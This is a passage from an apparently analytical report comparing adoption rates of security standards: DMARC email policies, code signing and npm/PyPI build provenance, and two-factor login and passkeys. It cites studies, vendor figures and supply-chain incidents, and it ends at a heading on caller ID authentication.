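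Email use matters too. After adjusting for popularity, Chenard found DMARC on 89.4% of domains that receive mail through Microsoft 365 and 80.6% of those on Google Workspace. He warns that this doesn't prove the provider caused the difference. A likelier explanation is that many domains without DMARC belong to websites that send little or no mail. Forgers can use those domains too, and the domains' owners could set DMARC to reject at almost no risk because they have little or no legitimate mail to lose.

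These figures are all population shares, and they cover only what domain owners publish. Mailbox providers decide whether to act on a policy, and an earlier study that Länge and colleagues cite found that providers often didn't.

### A government order that demanded reject

In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued *BOD 18-01*, which gave federal civilian agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC record with reporting enabled and one year to set a reject policy on every domain. Agencies had to submit a plan within 30 days and progress reports every month, and the department ran its own scans to check compliance. Its guidance included a cautious 13-step schedule from Google, which starts with monitoring, moves to quarantining 1% of failing mail and ends with rejecting all of it.

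The mail security firm Agari counted 1,144 federal domains the day before the deadline. According to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018), the share with DMARC had risen from about 18% to 85% in a year, and the share with a reject policy from under 10% to 74%. No adoption in the Karlsruhe data was nearly as fast.

Two competitors found lower adoption. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* (2018) reports DMARC on 74% of 1,311 domains and a reject policy on 62%. Valimail's *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow* (2018) gives 75% and 57% for 1,315 domains.

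The exemption for military and intelligence systems can't account for the gap. Agari's list included 65 defence and intelligence domains, none of them at reject, and leaving them out would raise its figure to about 79%. The longer lists explain part of the gap, but even if Valimail had only added 171 unprotected domains to Agari's list, the share at reject would be 65%, so the firms must have differed in other ways too. Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018) compared the Agari and Valimail results and concluded that at least 851 domains complied and at least 564 didn't, a compliance rate of about 60%. Proofpoint used the government's full list of civilian domains, so its 62% is probably the best single figure.

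The order doesn't account for the whole rise. An Internet Society audit found DMARC records at 20% of the top federal sites in May 2017 and at 38% that October, the month the order came out. The timing of later gains, however, points to the deadlines. By Proofpoint's count, only about 15% of domains had a reject policy in January 2018, when agencies needed just a record. Valimail's figure rose from 50% to 57% in the first half of October 2018.

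Domains that send no mail also made the total look better. Of the 278 domains in Agari's count with no policy or a policy of none, only 28 were inactive, which suggests that agencies had mostly dealt with the easy cases and were having trouble with the domains they used for real mail. Yet the work can go quickly with help. Valimail says its federal customers all met the deadline and took a median of three weeks, though it was advertising its service and would naturally mention its best results.

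CISA's instructions also conflict with the new standard. The order required a reject policy on every domain, while Herr and Levine now advise against one for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. The department evidently cared more about blocking forged government mail than about the convenience of staff on mailing lists. It could make that choice for its own agencies, but nobody has that authority over the internet's other domains.

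### Mailbox rules that accept none

Mailbox providers can refuse mail, though they can't order anyone to publish a policy. Kumaran (2023), a Gmail product manager, reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that a rule from the year before, requiring some form of authentication on every message, had cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 75%. He also announced stricter rules for bulk senders, who send 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo adopted similar rules.

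Since February 2024, Gmail has required these senders to use both SPF and DKIM, to align at least one of them with the From line, and to publish a DMARC record, though its policy can be none. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that, by Google's count, unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% that year, a drop of 265 billion. Nobody outside Google can check these figures. They also don't show how much of the drop came from honest senders setting up authentication, and how much from spammers who gave up or who switched to their own domains and passed the checks, as Mallory did with SPF and DKIM.

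The rules led many domain owners to publish records quickly. Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. It reports that most email marketers chose a DMARC policy of "none" and did not request reports. EasyDMARC likewise attributes the growth in adoption between 2023 and 2025 to companies meeting the mailbox providers' requirements.

Gmail's penalties reflect the same priorities. Since Google tightened enforcement in November 2025, mail that breaks the rules faces temporary or permanent rejection. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists codes for permanently refusing a bulk message that fails SPF or DKIM. For a missing DMARC record, it lists only temporary rate limits and the loss of help with delivery problems.

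The alignment rule gives some protection even where the domain owner's policy is none, because Gmail can refuse or demote bulk mail whose From line doesn't match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. But a fraudster who sends fifty forged invoices is far below the bulk threshold. Google generally handles alignment failures in such mail according to the domain owner's policy, so if that policy is none, only Google's other spam filters could stop the invoices.

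Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with a rule for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mail service, Outlook.com. Under its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, mail that breaks the rule goes to the junk folder first and may later be rejected. *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* confirms that Microsoft now rejects such mail. Microsoft also accepts a DMARC policy of "none". In a reply under *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, it explained that it wanted to move towards stricter authentication without major disruption to email. It left out business customers for now because their complex mail flows can break DMARC. Google's rules don't cover mail to business accounts either.

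Both kinds of compulsion mostly achieved what they required. Most agencies ordered to reach reject did so, and most marketers who needed a record published the weakest one that met the requirement. The comparison isn't clean, since the order covered about 1,300 domains under one government, while the mailbox rules reached millions of unrelated owners. Mailbox providers could require quarantine or reject next, but they would then be responsible for much of the legitimate mail that was lost.

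Some domain owners have adopted stricter policies without being required to. EasyDMARC found that 62.7% of Fortune 500 companies had a policy of quarantine or reject in 2025 (as quoted by DMARCguard), and more than 80% did by early 2026. These companies have well-known names to protect and staff who can track down every server that sends their mail. Just over half of the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private companies, still had a policy of none.

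## Code signing: app stores against open registries

Mailbox providers accepted weak DMARC policies partly because stricter rules would have blocked legitimate mail to their users. Apple had no older apps to break when it opened the iPhone's app store in July 2008, and it required a signature on every app from the first day. Open-source software grew up on sites where almost anyone could upload a program without signing it, and signing stayed rare on most of them. Software is therefore the closest case in the reference class to a test of the same technique with and without an enforcer.

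A signed program carries a digital signature and a certificate that names its developer. Microsoft introduced its version, Authenticode, in 1996. As with websites and email, the signature shows who released the program and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the program is safe, because criminals can sign malware and honest companies can sign programs with security holes.

### Where the operating system decides

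An iPhone won't run an app without a signature that traces back to Apple, even in the European Union, where Apple has had to allow other app stores since 2024.

Macs already had decades of unsigned software, so Apple tightened its rules on the Mac in stages. Gatekeeper arrived with OS X Mountain Lion in July 2012. By default it opened downloaded programs only if they came from Apple's store or from a developer with an Apple certificate, though users could get past it by right-clicking the program. In June 2018 Apple announced notarisation, in which developers upload each program and Apple's servers scan it for malware before approving it. Apple required this of new developers in spring 2019 and of everyone else with macOS Catalina that October. It exempted programs built before June 2019 and relaxed some technical conditions until February 2020, so the rules took full effect about 20 months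 after the announcement. In 2024 Apple removed the right-click shortcut, so users must now go through the system settings to open an unapproved program.

Windows still runs ordinary programs without a signature, though it may warn the user first. It is stricter about drivers, which control hardware and have nearly unlimited access to the computer. The 64-bit edition of Windows Vista, released to consumers in January 2007, refused to load unsigned drivers, while the 32-bit edition still accepted them. Manufacturers had to rebuild their drivers for 64-bit Windows anyway, so the rule broke little that already worked. In 2016 Microsoft began requiring its own signature on new drivers, but it exempted computers upgraded from older versions of Windows and drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015.

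Close to 100% of software on these systems is signed because the rule requires it, apart from software that the rule exempts or users deliberately allow. Apple and Microsoft achieved this by introducing the requirement with a new platform or by exempting old software. Neither had to solve Bob's problem with unsigned email, because a missing signature on a new program meant that its developer had ignored a known rule.

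### Where signing was optional

Most software includes free components, called packages, that developers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) compared four registries with different approaches to signing. They counted the signatures on projects with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023 and tested whether each signature was valid.

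| Registry | Contents | Policy on signing | Signed, 2023 | Valid, among signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | Optional, with its own tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central's signing rule produced signatures on nearly everything, but other people often couldn't verify them. Over 99% of the failures were problems with the public key, which had usually expired or gone missing. The 72.9% share of valid signatures is slightly too low, because it counts a signature as invalid if the key has since expired, even if the key was valid at signing. Counting all the expired keys as valid would raise the share to about 88%, which is too high, because some maintainers signed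 with keys that had already expired. Docker Hub had a perfect score because its tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad signature.

Schorlemmer and colleagues then looked for changes in signing in the six months after various events. Signing on PyPI fell after March 2018, when the site removed the parts of its pages that encouraged it. Signing on Docker Hub rose after a September 2019 update that displayed more information about each image. A break-in at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced over 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there barely changed. Signing did not noticeably change in any of the registries in response to the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which hackers had slipped malware into a company's signed updates, or to the government orders that followed.

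The study concludes that registry policy affects how many packages are signed and that tools affect how many signatures are valid. The before-and-after evidence is limited because there were only a few policy changes to study. PyPI's 2018 change also coincided with a small but statistically significant shift on Docker Hub, which it is very unlikely to have caused. But noise of that size can't explain the difference between 97% and 1%.

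Outside Maven Central, a file was about 40 times as likely to be signed if an earlier version of the same package had been. This may be because learning to sign takes effort only once, as Schorlemmer and colleagues suggest, or because the few maintainers who sign care more than the rest.

PyPI stopped accepting signatures made with PGP, an encryption system from 1991, on 23 May 2023. Its administrator Stufft (2023) explained why in *Removing PGP from PyPI*. Over three years, 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures. Only 36% of the keys could be used to check a package, because about 30% weren't on the major public key servers and nearly half of the others had expired or failed for other reasons. Even if the usable keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered just 0.3% of the files uploaded. Supporting PGP also made work for the volunteers who maintained the site.

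In the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant recalled finding signatures on 4% of uploads in 2016. Another replied that low use didn't prove low demand, because PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that they would drop the feature. That objection is consistent with the measured fall in use after 2018, but it doesn't change the fact that nobody could check some of the signatures.

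### Signatures without a key to look after

Most of the failures on Maven Central and PyPI involved keys that people had to store, renew and publish for years. Sigstore, an open-source project that began in 2021, removes that chore through what its developers call keyless signing. The name is misleading, since there is still a key, but it lasts only minutes:

1. The maintainer releases a new version through a build service such as GitHub Actions, which turns the project's source code into a package on its own servers.
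2. The service gives the build an identity token, a signed statement of which project and which release script is running.
3. The build generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. The authority checks the token and returns a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the key to that project and script.
5. The build signs a record of the package's fingerprint, its source repository and the exact version of the code, and then discards the private key.
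6. A public log stores the signature with the time, so that a verifier can later confirm that it dates from those ten minutes.

The signed record, called build provenance, links a package to the public source code it came from. According to LWN, a Linux news site, one drawback is that Sigstore relies on only a few identity providers.

With trusted publishing, registries accept the same identity token instead of the long-lived upload passwords that attackers used to steal from maintainers. PyPI introduced it in April 2023 and npm in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

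npm, which GitHub owns, began to accept provenance in April 2023, as GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) announced. Maintainers had to ask for it with an extra option. PyPI followed in November 2024 and made provenance automatic for projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub release script, Sigstore reports. PyPI also tests each record on arrival and refuses any that it can't verify, according to PyPI (2024), so it can't fill up with useless signatures again.

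The share of packages with provenance depends heavily on what each source counts. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest release of each package in four registries. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. PyPI (2025) counted uploads in its review of the year.

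| What was counted | Share with provenance |
|---|---|
| All packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems, about May 2026 (Solarin and colleagues) | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the registry |
| All uploads to PyPI in 2025 (PyPI) | 17% |
| Random npm packages with regular releases, 2026 (Santos-Grueiro) | 25.9% |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases, 2026 (Santos-Grueiro) | 51.4% |

The figures are more consistent than they seem. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only about 14% of randomly drawn packages released often enough to qualify. If the others had no provenance, the 25.9% of qualifying packages that had it would be about 3.5% of all packages, which is within the range that Solarin and colleagues found. Millions of abandoned packages will never publish a new version, so the share of all packages with provenance will stay low whatever active maintainers do.

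The most striking figure for forecasting is the 17% of PyPI uploads that had provenance. PGP signatures had reached at most 4% of uploads, and provenance records passed that level within about a year of launch. More than 20% of uploads in 2025 came through trusted publishing, which makes provenance easy to add, so roughly four-fifths of those uploads had it. Most of their maintainers probably never decided anything about signing, just as many website owners got HTTPS because their hosting company turned it on.

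### Few installers check

Provenance protects users only if the program that installs packages checks it. On npm, users have to run a separate command to do this, according to *Are we attested yet?*, a site that tracks provenance among the top 500 packages. Python's *PEP 740*, the standard behind PyPI's provenance records, makes no recommendation on whether pip, the usual Python installer, should check them, and it does not recommend requiring them for uploads.

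Releases of the Python interpreter carried Sigstore signatures for several years while hardly anyone checked them, according to PyCoder's Weekly. The people who repackage Python for operating systems are mostly volunteers who already had a working PGP check, and many of those systems didn't offer the tool for checking Sigstore signatures.

In November 2025 pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, went further by adding an optional setting that refuses a package version if its proof of origin is weaker than an earlier version's. The setting avoids Bob's problem because it requires proof only from projects that have already supplied it. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub projects that had turned it on.

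In a September 2026 test, the setting blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. One file, version 6.3.1 of a component called semver, caused 14 of the 16 refusals. It was a security fix that a maintainer published by hand in 2023, without provenance, after newer versions had already been published with it. The setting treated the fix as a possible takeover, and 994 of the projects that use the setting have had to write an exception for it. Such lapses aren't unusual. Of 188 packages on npm and PyPI that had ever published a stable release with proof of origin, 19 later published one without it.

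The setting also misses most attacks because it needs an earlier proof to compare against. Of 1,654 npm packages compromised since 2023, only 17.5% had one. That figure is uncertain because two large campaigns account for about half of the cases.

### Worms that changed the rules

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing maintainers' credentials and publishing infected versions of their packages. GitHub removed more than 500 packages, then announced that npm would soon allow only three ways to publish: by hand with two-factor login, with an upload token that expires after seven days, or through trusted publishing. GitHub had launched trusted publishing that July and meant to let it spread on its own, but decided that would be too slow given the attacks.

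Schorlemmer and colleagues reported that earlier attacks hadn't led maintainers to sign, and there is little evidence that Shai-Hulud did so directly. It did, however, lead the registry's owner to change the rules for everyone. The new rules concern how maintainers log in and don't mention signing, but npm's trusted publishing attaches provenance automatically, so the rules should still raise the share of packages that have it.

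In June 2026 npm announced a version of its installer that disables install scripts, which Shai-Hulud had used to run its code, as Poireault (2026) reports in *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*. In October GitHub fixed a weakness in trusted publishing. A package could keep trusting a repository name after its owner had given it up, so anyone who claimed the name could publish the package. Trusted-publishing settings that nobody has validated now expire after 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). None of these changes requires packages to have provenance or installers to check it.

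### Valid signatures on malicious code

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, carried drivers signed with a key stolen from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company. The certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate in July 2010, declaring that it should no longer be trusted. Within days researchers found a related driver signed with a key stolen from another Taiwanese company, JMicron.

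Revocation can also disable legitimate programs signed with the same key. Signers can limit this damage by having an independent service timestamp each signature, which lets the certificate authority revoke only those made after the key was stolen. Old exemptions also weaken revocation. When hackers leaked Nvidia's signing keys in 2022, the certificates had already expired, but Windows could still load drivers signed with one of them because of its exemption for certificates issued before July 2015.

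Since June 2023, industry rules have required developers to keep the keys for new code-signing certificates in a hardware device, so that a thief can't copy a key and use it elsewhere. A thief who controls a company's computers can still use the device to sign code. The SolarWinds hackers didn't need the key, because they changed the program before the company signed it.

Apple's scan can miss malware too. In August 2020 researchers found that Apple had notarised a version of Shlayer, common Mac adware. Apple revoked its approval, but within days the attackers had new notarised copies. Because Apple both grants approval and makes the operating system, it could revoke those too, for every Mac at once, which no open registry can do for its users.

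Keyless signing leaves no long-lived key to steal, so attackers have turned to the build. In May 2026, a successor to Shai-Hulud took over the release process of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools, and published 84 malicious files. Each had valid provenance that named the right project and release script. According to the post-mortem by SLSA (2026), a project that grades how far people can trust build records, the records were accurate, but the build had run the attackers' code. npm's provenance meets the second of SLSA's build levels, which doesn't require the build service to isolate builds from one another or keep signing credentials out of their reach. The third level requires both, and SLSA says a service that met it would have stopped this attack.

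Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishing. In September 2026 the security firm CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised package with valid provenance (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*).

A stronger check is to rebuild the package from its public source code and compare the result with the published file. Solarin and colleagues tried this on 34,005 packages. Among the rebuilds that finished, 53% to 87% of packages without provenance matched, depending on the registry. Packages with provenance did much better overall, but mainly because careful projects are the ones that adopt it. Using the provenance record to find the source code, instead of guessing from other clues, raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points.

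Delaying installation of new releases also works well. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases, and found that half of the releases were gone within about three hours. An installer that refused any version less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41 without checking signatures. pnpm's setting would have caught the other five, though in most of the cases it flags, the attackers could have bypassed it by adding provenance.

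## Two-factor authentication and passkeys

The Shai-Hulud worm used stolen logins to spread through npm, and criminals use stolen passwords to break into ordinary people's email and bank accounts. Two-factor authentication adds a step after the password, usually one that only the holder of a particular phone can complete. Most of the people who have to adopt it are private individuals with no IT department, and nearly all of them left it off while it was optional. Fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used it in January 2018, and 2.6% of active Twitter accounts did in late 2021. When GitHub required it for contributing code, about 95% of the people it asked complied.

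### Codes, prompts and keys

In text-message authentication, the website texts the user a short code to type in. A criminal who persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card receives the codes instead. An authenticator app avoids the phone network. At setup, the user scans a barcode that gives the app a secret number, which the website also keeps. The app and the website each use the secret and the current time to compute a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds. The login succeeds if the code the user enters from the app matches the website's.

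A push prompt lets the user approve a new login by tapping on a phone where they're already logged in. An attacker who has the password can trigger prompts repeatedly until the user approves one. Many apps therefore make the user enter a number shown on the login screen, which the victim of such an attack can't see. A hardware security key is a small device, often plugged into a USB port, that holds a private key and signs a message from the website when the user touches the device.

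A fake login page can defeat both codes and prompts. Suppose Mallory copies the login page of bank.example to bannk.example and sends Alice a link. Alice types her password and her six-digit code, and Mallory's software enters both on the real site within seconds. The code is correct, so the bank lets Mallory in.

In 2019 Periwinkle Doerfler, Kurt Thomas and colleagues published a study of about 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google's summary of the results shows how much the method matters:

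| Second step | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Push prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even a text code was far better than a password alone. Phishing kits that relay codes have become more common since then, so the figures for text codes and prompts would probably be worse today.

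### How a passkey works

A passkey brings the security key's method to ordinary phones and computers, and it usually replaces the password as well. Logging in to bank.example works like this:

1. When Alice creates the passkey, her phone generates a key pair for bank.example alone. It keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one.
2. At each login, the bank sends a fresh random number.
3. Alice's browser passes that number to the phone, together with the domain it is actually connected to.
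4. Alice unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint, face or PIN. This check happens on the phone, and the bank never receives her fingerprint.
5. The phone signs the random number and the domain, and the bank tests the signature with the public key.

On bannk.example the phone finds no passkey for that domain, so Alice has nothing to give away. Mallory can't relay a signature either, because it would name the wrong domain. Chrome's users had ignored the company name beside the address, but passkeys don't rely on users to notice an odd address, because the software compares the domains. Muncaster (2026) points out in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* that hackers who break into the real website don't get the private keys either.

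Apple, Google and password managers can copy passkeys between a user's devices, which helps when a phone breaks. Other passkeys never leave one device.

A passkey protects only the logins that use it. If the bank still accepts a password and a text code, Mallory can use the page to collect those instead. As with DMARC, a service can offer the proof without requiring it, and that is what most services do.

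### Ten years of leaving it to users

Google introduced two-factor login for business accounts in 2010, after Chinese hackers had targeted the email of human rights activists, and opened it to everyone in early 2011, according to New America. *Two-factor authentication* (Petsas, Tsirantonakis and colleagues, 2015) estimated that 6.4% of Google accounts used it, based on starting password recovery for more than 100,000 accounts and looking at which options Google offered. In January 2018 the Google engineer Grzegorz Milka said that under 10% of active accounts used it, according to The Register's *Who's using 2FA?* (2018). Dropbox's head of security told KrebsOnSecurity (2016) that less than 1% of the company's 500 million registered users had turned the feature on, though that total must include many dormant accounts.

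Twitter regularly published the share of active accounts using two-factor authentication. WeLiveSecurity (2021) gives 2.3% for the second half of 2020, and *Account Security*, published by the company under its later name, X, gives 2.5% and 2.6% for the two halves of 2021. On a logistic curve that eventually reaches everyone, that pace implies a 10-to-90 time of about 35 years, or 26 to 52 years allowing for rounding in the published figures. *Twitter reveals surprisingly low two-factor auth (2FA) adoption rate*, which silversurfer reposted on a security forum, reports that 79.6% of the few adopters used text codes, the weakest method, and 0.5% used a security key.

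Duo's *Two-Step Verification or Two Factor* cites research by Google and the University of California in which only 3.1% of people turned on two-step verification after recovering a hijacked account.

Surveys gave much higher numbers. In Duo's *The 2019 State of the Auth Report* (2019), 28% of respondents used two-factor login in 2017 and 53% in 2019. Duo sells two-factor login, which may have influenced the results, but the units also differ. The survey counted people who used a second step anywhere, perhaps because their bank required it, while Google and Twitter each counted accounts on their own service, where it was optional. The same difference in units affects the passkey figures.

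Uptake has been low even though two-factor login doesn't have the bootstrapping problem that held back signed email. Someone who turned on Google's second step in 2011 got its full protection that day, whether or not anyone else used it. But every new login took extra effort, while the benefit was protection from an attack that might never happen. Many people also didn't know about the option. The Washington Times (2018) reports that 56% of respondents in Duo's 2017 survey hadn't heard of two-factor login.

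### Higher uptake at work

Employers can require their staff to use a second step. Okta, which runs logins for companies, reported that 64% of its customers' users signed in with one in January 2023, nearly double the share in early 2020, and that 90% of administrators did. By January 2025 the overall share was 70%. Microsoft's numbers were much lower. It reported a second step on 11% of business accounts in January 2020, and in December 2021 it said 22% of the organisations using its login service had strong authentication in place. Both companies are vendors reporting their own data, and they measured different things. Okta's customers have paid specifically for login security, whereas many of Microsoft's got the login service with their office software.

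Google began requiring its own staff to use hardware keys in early 2017. In July 2018, it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the change.

Passkeys are less established. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard, surveyed 1,400 people who help decide how staff log in at organisations with at least 500 employees. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (FIDO Alliance, 2026) reports that 68% of the organisations had deployed passkeys or were rolling out or testing them, but only 30% said their employees used passkeys more than any other login method. At 57%, staff mostly used passwords, alone or with a code or prompt. Security professionals aren't much ahead. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a survey by Okta and Yubico, a maker of security keys, 87%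 of them knew about passkeys but 43% still used passwords at work.

### When it stopped being optional

Four large programmes made a second step the default or a requirement:

| Programme | Start | Who had to use it | Reach | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's automatic enrolment | 2021 | Users with suitable recovery details on file | Over 150 million accounts | Under a year |
| GitHub's requirement | March 2023 | Code contributors, in batches | About 95% of those asked in 2023 | About 10 months |
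| Microsoft's administrator rule | October 2024 | Anyone signing in to the Azure cloud's management website | All customer organisations | 5 months |
| EU payment rules | September 2019 | Customers of banks and payment firms | Most electronic payments by value, early 2023 | Over 3 years |

Google announced its plan in May 2021 and reported the results in February 2022. It had also required the second step of more than two million YouTube creators. Google said the number of compromised accounts fell by half among all these users. It has published no comparison group. It also chose accounts that were ready for the change, so the effect on everyone else could be different. The drop is much smaller than the stopping rates in Google's 2019 tests would suggest, probably because Google already gave suspicious logins an extra check, so the new step caught only some of the attacks that still got through.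 The 150 million accounts were at most 15% of Gmail's users, who already numbered over a billion in 2016.

When GitHub announced the requirement in May 2022, about 16.5% of its active users had a second step. From March 2023 it notified contributors in groups, starting with small ones, and gave each person 45 days to comply. Those who missed the deadline could delay for another week, after which GitHub limited their access until they complied. The 95% covers people who received the notice. Among all active contributors, GitHub reported a smaller effect, a 54% rise in the number with a second step. Developers are also easier to convert than most people, since they know the technology and need the account for work.

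Microsoft announced its two-factor rule in 2024 and applied it to the Azure management website first, because an attacker who gets into an administrator's account can reach everything the organisation keeps there. Command-line tools, which many customers run from automated scripts, followed in October 2025. Organisations with technical obstacles could ask for more time. The rule reached every customer in five months partly because it covered only administrators, a small group whose employers had already bought the service.

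The European rules are the only law among the four. They normally require a payment to involve two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have and something they are. The rules took effect on 14 September 2019, but many online shops and banks weren't ready, so regulators allowed until the end of 2020 for online card payments, and Britain waited until March 2022. The rules exempt many payments, including most online ones under €30. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority reported in 2024 that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rules may not apply. Some of that difference would exist without the rules, because cross-border payments attract more fraud.

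Changing a default is gentler than imposing a requirement. Google made passkeys its default for personal accounts in 2023, and Microsoft did the same for new accounts in May 2025. SC Media's *Passkey use doubles year over year; Google, Amazon lead in authentications* reports that passwordless sign-ins at Microsoft then rose by 120%. Full requirements for consumers are still rare, but Muncaster reports that LY Corporation has given Yahoo Japan's users until spring 2027 to switch to passkeys.

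### Passkeys in 2026

The FIDO Alliance estimated in May 2026 that people were using 5 billion passkeys, up from about 3 billion the previous October, the figure in Expert Insights' *Passkeys Are Twice As Successful As Other Authentication Methods, Says FIDO*. FIDO Alliance (2026) says that it calculated the new total from public data and its own, which outsiders can't check. The total also hides how many people have a passkey, because one person can have dozens. More useful figures separate the ability to use a passkey from having one and from logging in with it:

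| Source and date | Could use one | Have one | Use one to log in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO Alliance, nine large companies, October 2025 | 93% of accounts | 36% of accounts | 26% of logins |
| FIDO Alliance, survey in ten countries, April 2026 | – | 75% of people | 49% of people say they usually do |
| Dashlane, its own users, July 2025 to June 2026 | – | 57% of people | 8–28% of logins, depending on the site |

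The company figures come from FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025). They cover companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok, which had all offered passkeys for one to three years, so they describe the leaders in passkey adoption. SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026) reports that one in four major services, including Netflix and Spotify, still did not offer passkeys in June 2026.

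*World Passkey Day* (2026), from the passkey vendor Corbado, calculates adoption by multiplying three factors: the share of users who could create a passkey, the share of those who do, and how often they then use it. At FIDO's nine companies this gives roughly 0.93 × 0.39 × 0.72 = 0.26, if people with passkeys log in about as often as everyone else. The biggest loss is at the second step, where about six in ten eligible accounts don't have a passkey.

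The survey's 75% includes anyone with a passkey on at least one account, and Duo's surveys counted two-factor login the same way. The passkey survey covered only people who regularly log in to online services, and the share ranged from 64% in France to 88% in China and India. Dashlane, a password manager, has records of what its customers actually did, but people who pay for a password manager care more about logins than most. Dashlane has also noted that Google and Apple users often keep passkeys in those companies' systems, where Dashlane can't count them.

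Dashlane's data shows the passkey share rising at Google and Amazon but falling at eBay. In 2024 the shares were 4.4% at Google, 5% at Amazon and 13.8% at eBay, according to Thurrott's *These are the Sites Driving Passkey Adoption*. By 2026 they were 28%, 17% and 8%. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, Google's rise implies that going from 10% to 90% takes about four years, and Amazon's implies about six and a half. Both estimates rest on two measurements, and eBay's decline is a reason to be careful with them. The 2024 figures may count users, while the 2026 figures count logins.

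Governments are beginning to offer passkeys too. The British government started rolling them out in September 2026 to the more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login, its shared login for public services (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

### Lost phones and failed logins

Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues also measured how extra login checks affected 1.2 million legitimate Google users. Users failed to get in at first in 52% of cases, though 97% reached their accounts within a short time. According to Google's summary, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked for it, and 34% couldn't recall their second email address. Google ran these checks only when a login looked suspicious, often because the user was travelling or had a new device, so everyday logins would go better. But at that rate, if a service gave such a check to 100 million people,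 three million would still be locked out after a short time.

Milka said Google hadn't made the second step compulsory because of how many people it might drive out if "we force them to use additional security." About a tenth of the users who turned it on had trouble with the text codes, according to *Less than 10% of Gmail users have Two-Factor Authentication Enabled* (2018).

Passwords also cause friction, particularly for shops. In FIDO's 2026 survey, 47% of people said they were likely to abandon a purchase or login if they had forgotten the password, though the share was 25% in Japan and 64% in India. The nine companies' records are better evidence because they cover actual logins, while the survey asked people to predict their own behavior. In those records, 93% of passkey logins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. FIDO Alliance adds that passkeys cut login time by 73%.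 The gap in success rates probably overstates the gain for a typical customer. People who have set up a passkey tend to be regular users on their own devices, and the failures of other methods may include criminals trying stolen passwords, which ought to fail.

Passkeys make logging in easier, but losing the device is still a problem. A third of the organisations in FIDO's workforce survey called device recovery and account restoration a barrier, although 89% were confident that they could restore an employee's access. Most relied on an administrator, a backup device or a manager who could vouch for the person, but someone with a free personal email account has no administrator or manager to turn to.

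The service therefore needs an automatic way to restore access, which an attacker can also try to use. If it sends a reset link by email, anyone who controls the email account can take over the other one, however strong the passkey. Copying passkeys between devices avoids many lockouts, but it makes the user's Apple, Google or password-manager account the target. Among organisations that reported technical obstacles, 39% worried that copied passkeys could leave the company's control. To reduce the risk of lockout, four weeks after contributors set up their second step, GitHub asked them to confirm that it still worked, while those with a problem could still log in and fix it.

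## Caller ID authentication and DNSSEC: two slower cases

Every standard covered so far spread quickly for at least one period, such as the five years in which HTTPS became the norm in Chrome or the ten months in which GitHub moved most of its contributors to two-factor login. The reference class includes caller ID authentication and DNSSEC to balance these successes. US law has required phone companies to sign calls since June 2021, yet about 45% of calls in the best public sample arrived unsigned in August 2026. DNSSEC has been ready for general use since 2010, but only about 7% of domains use it.

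### How a phone company signs a call

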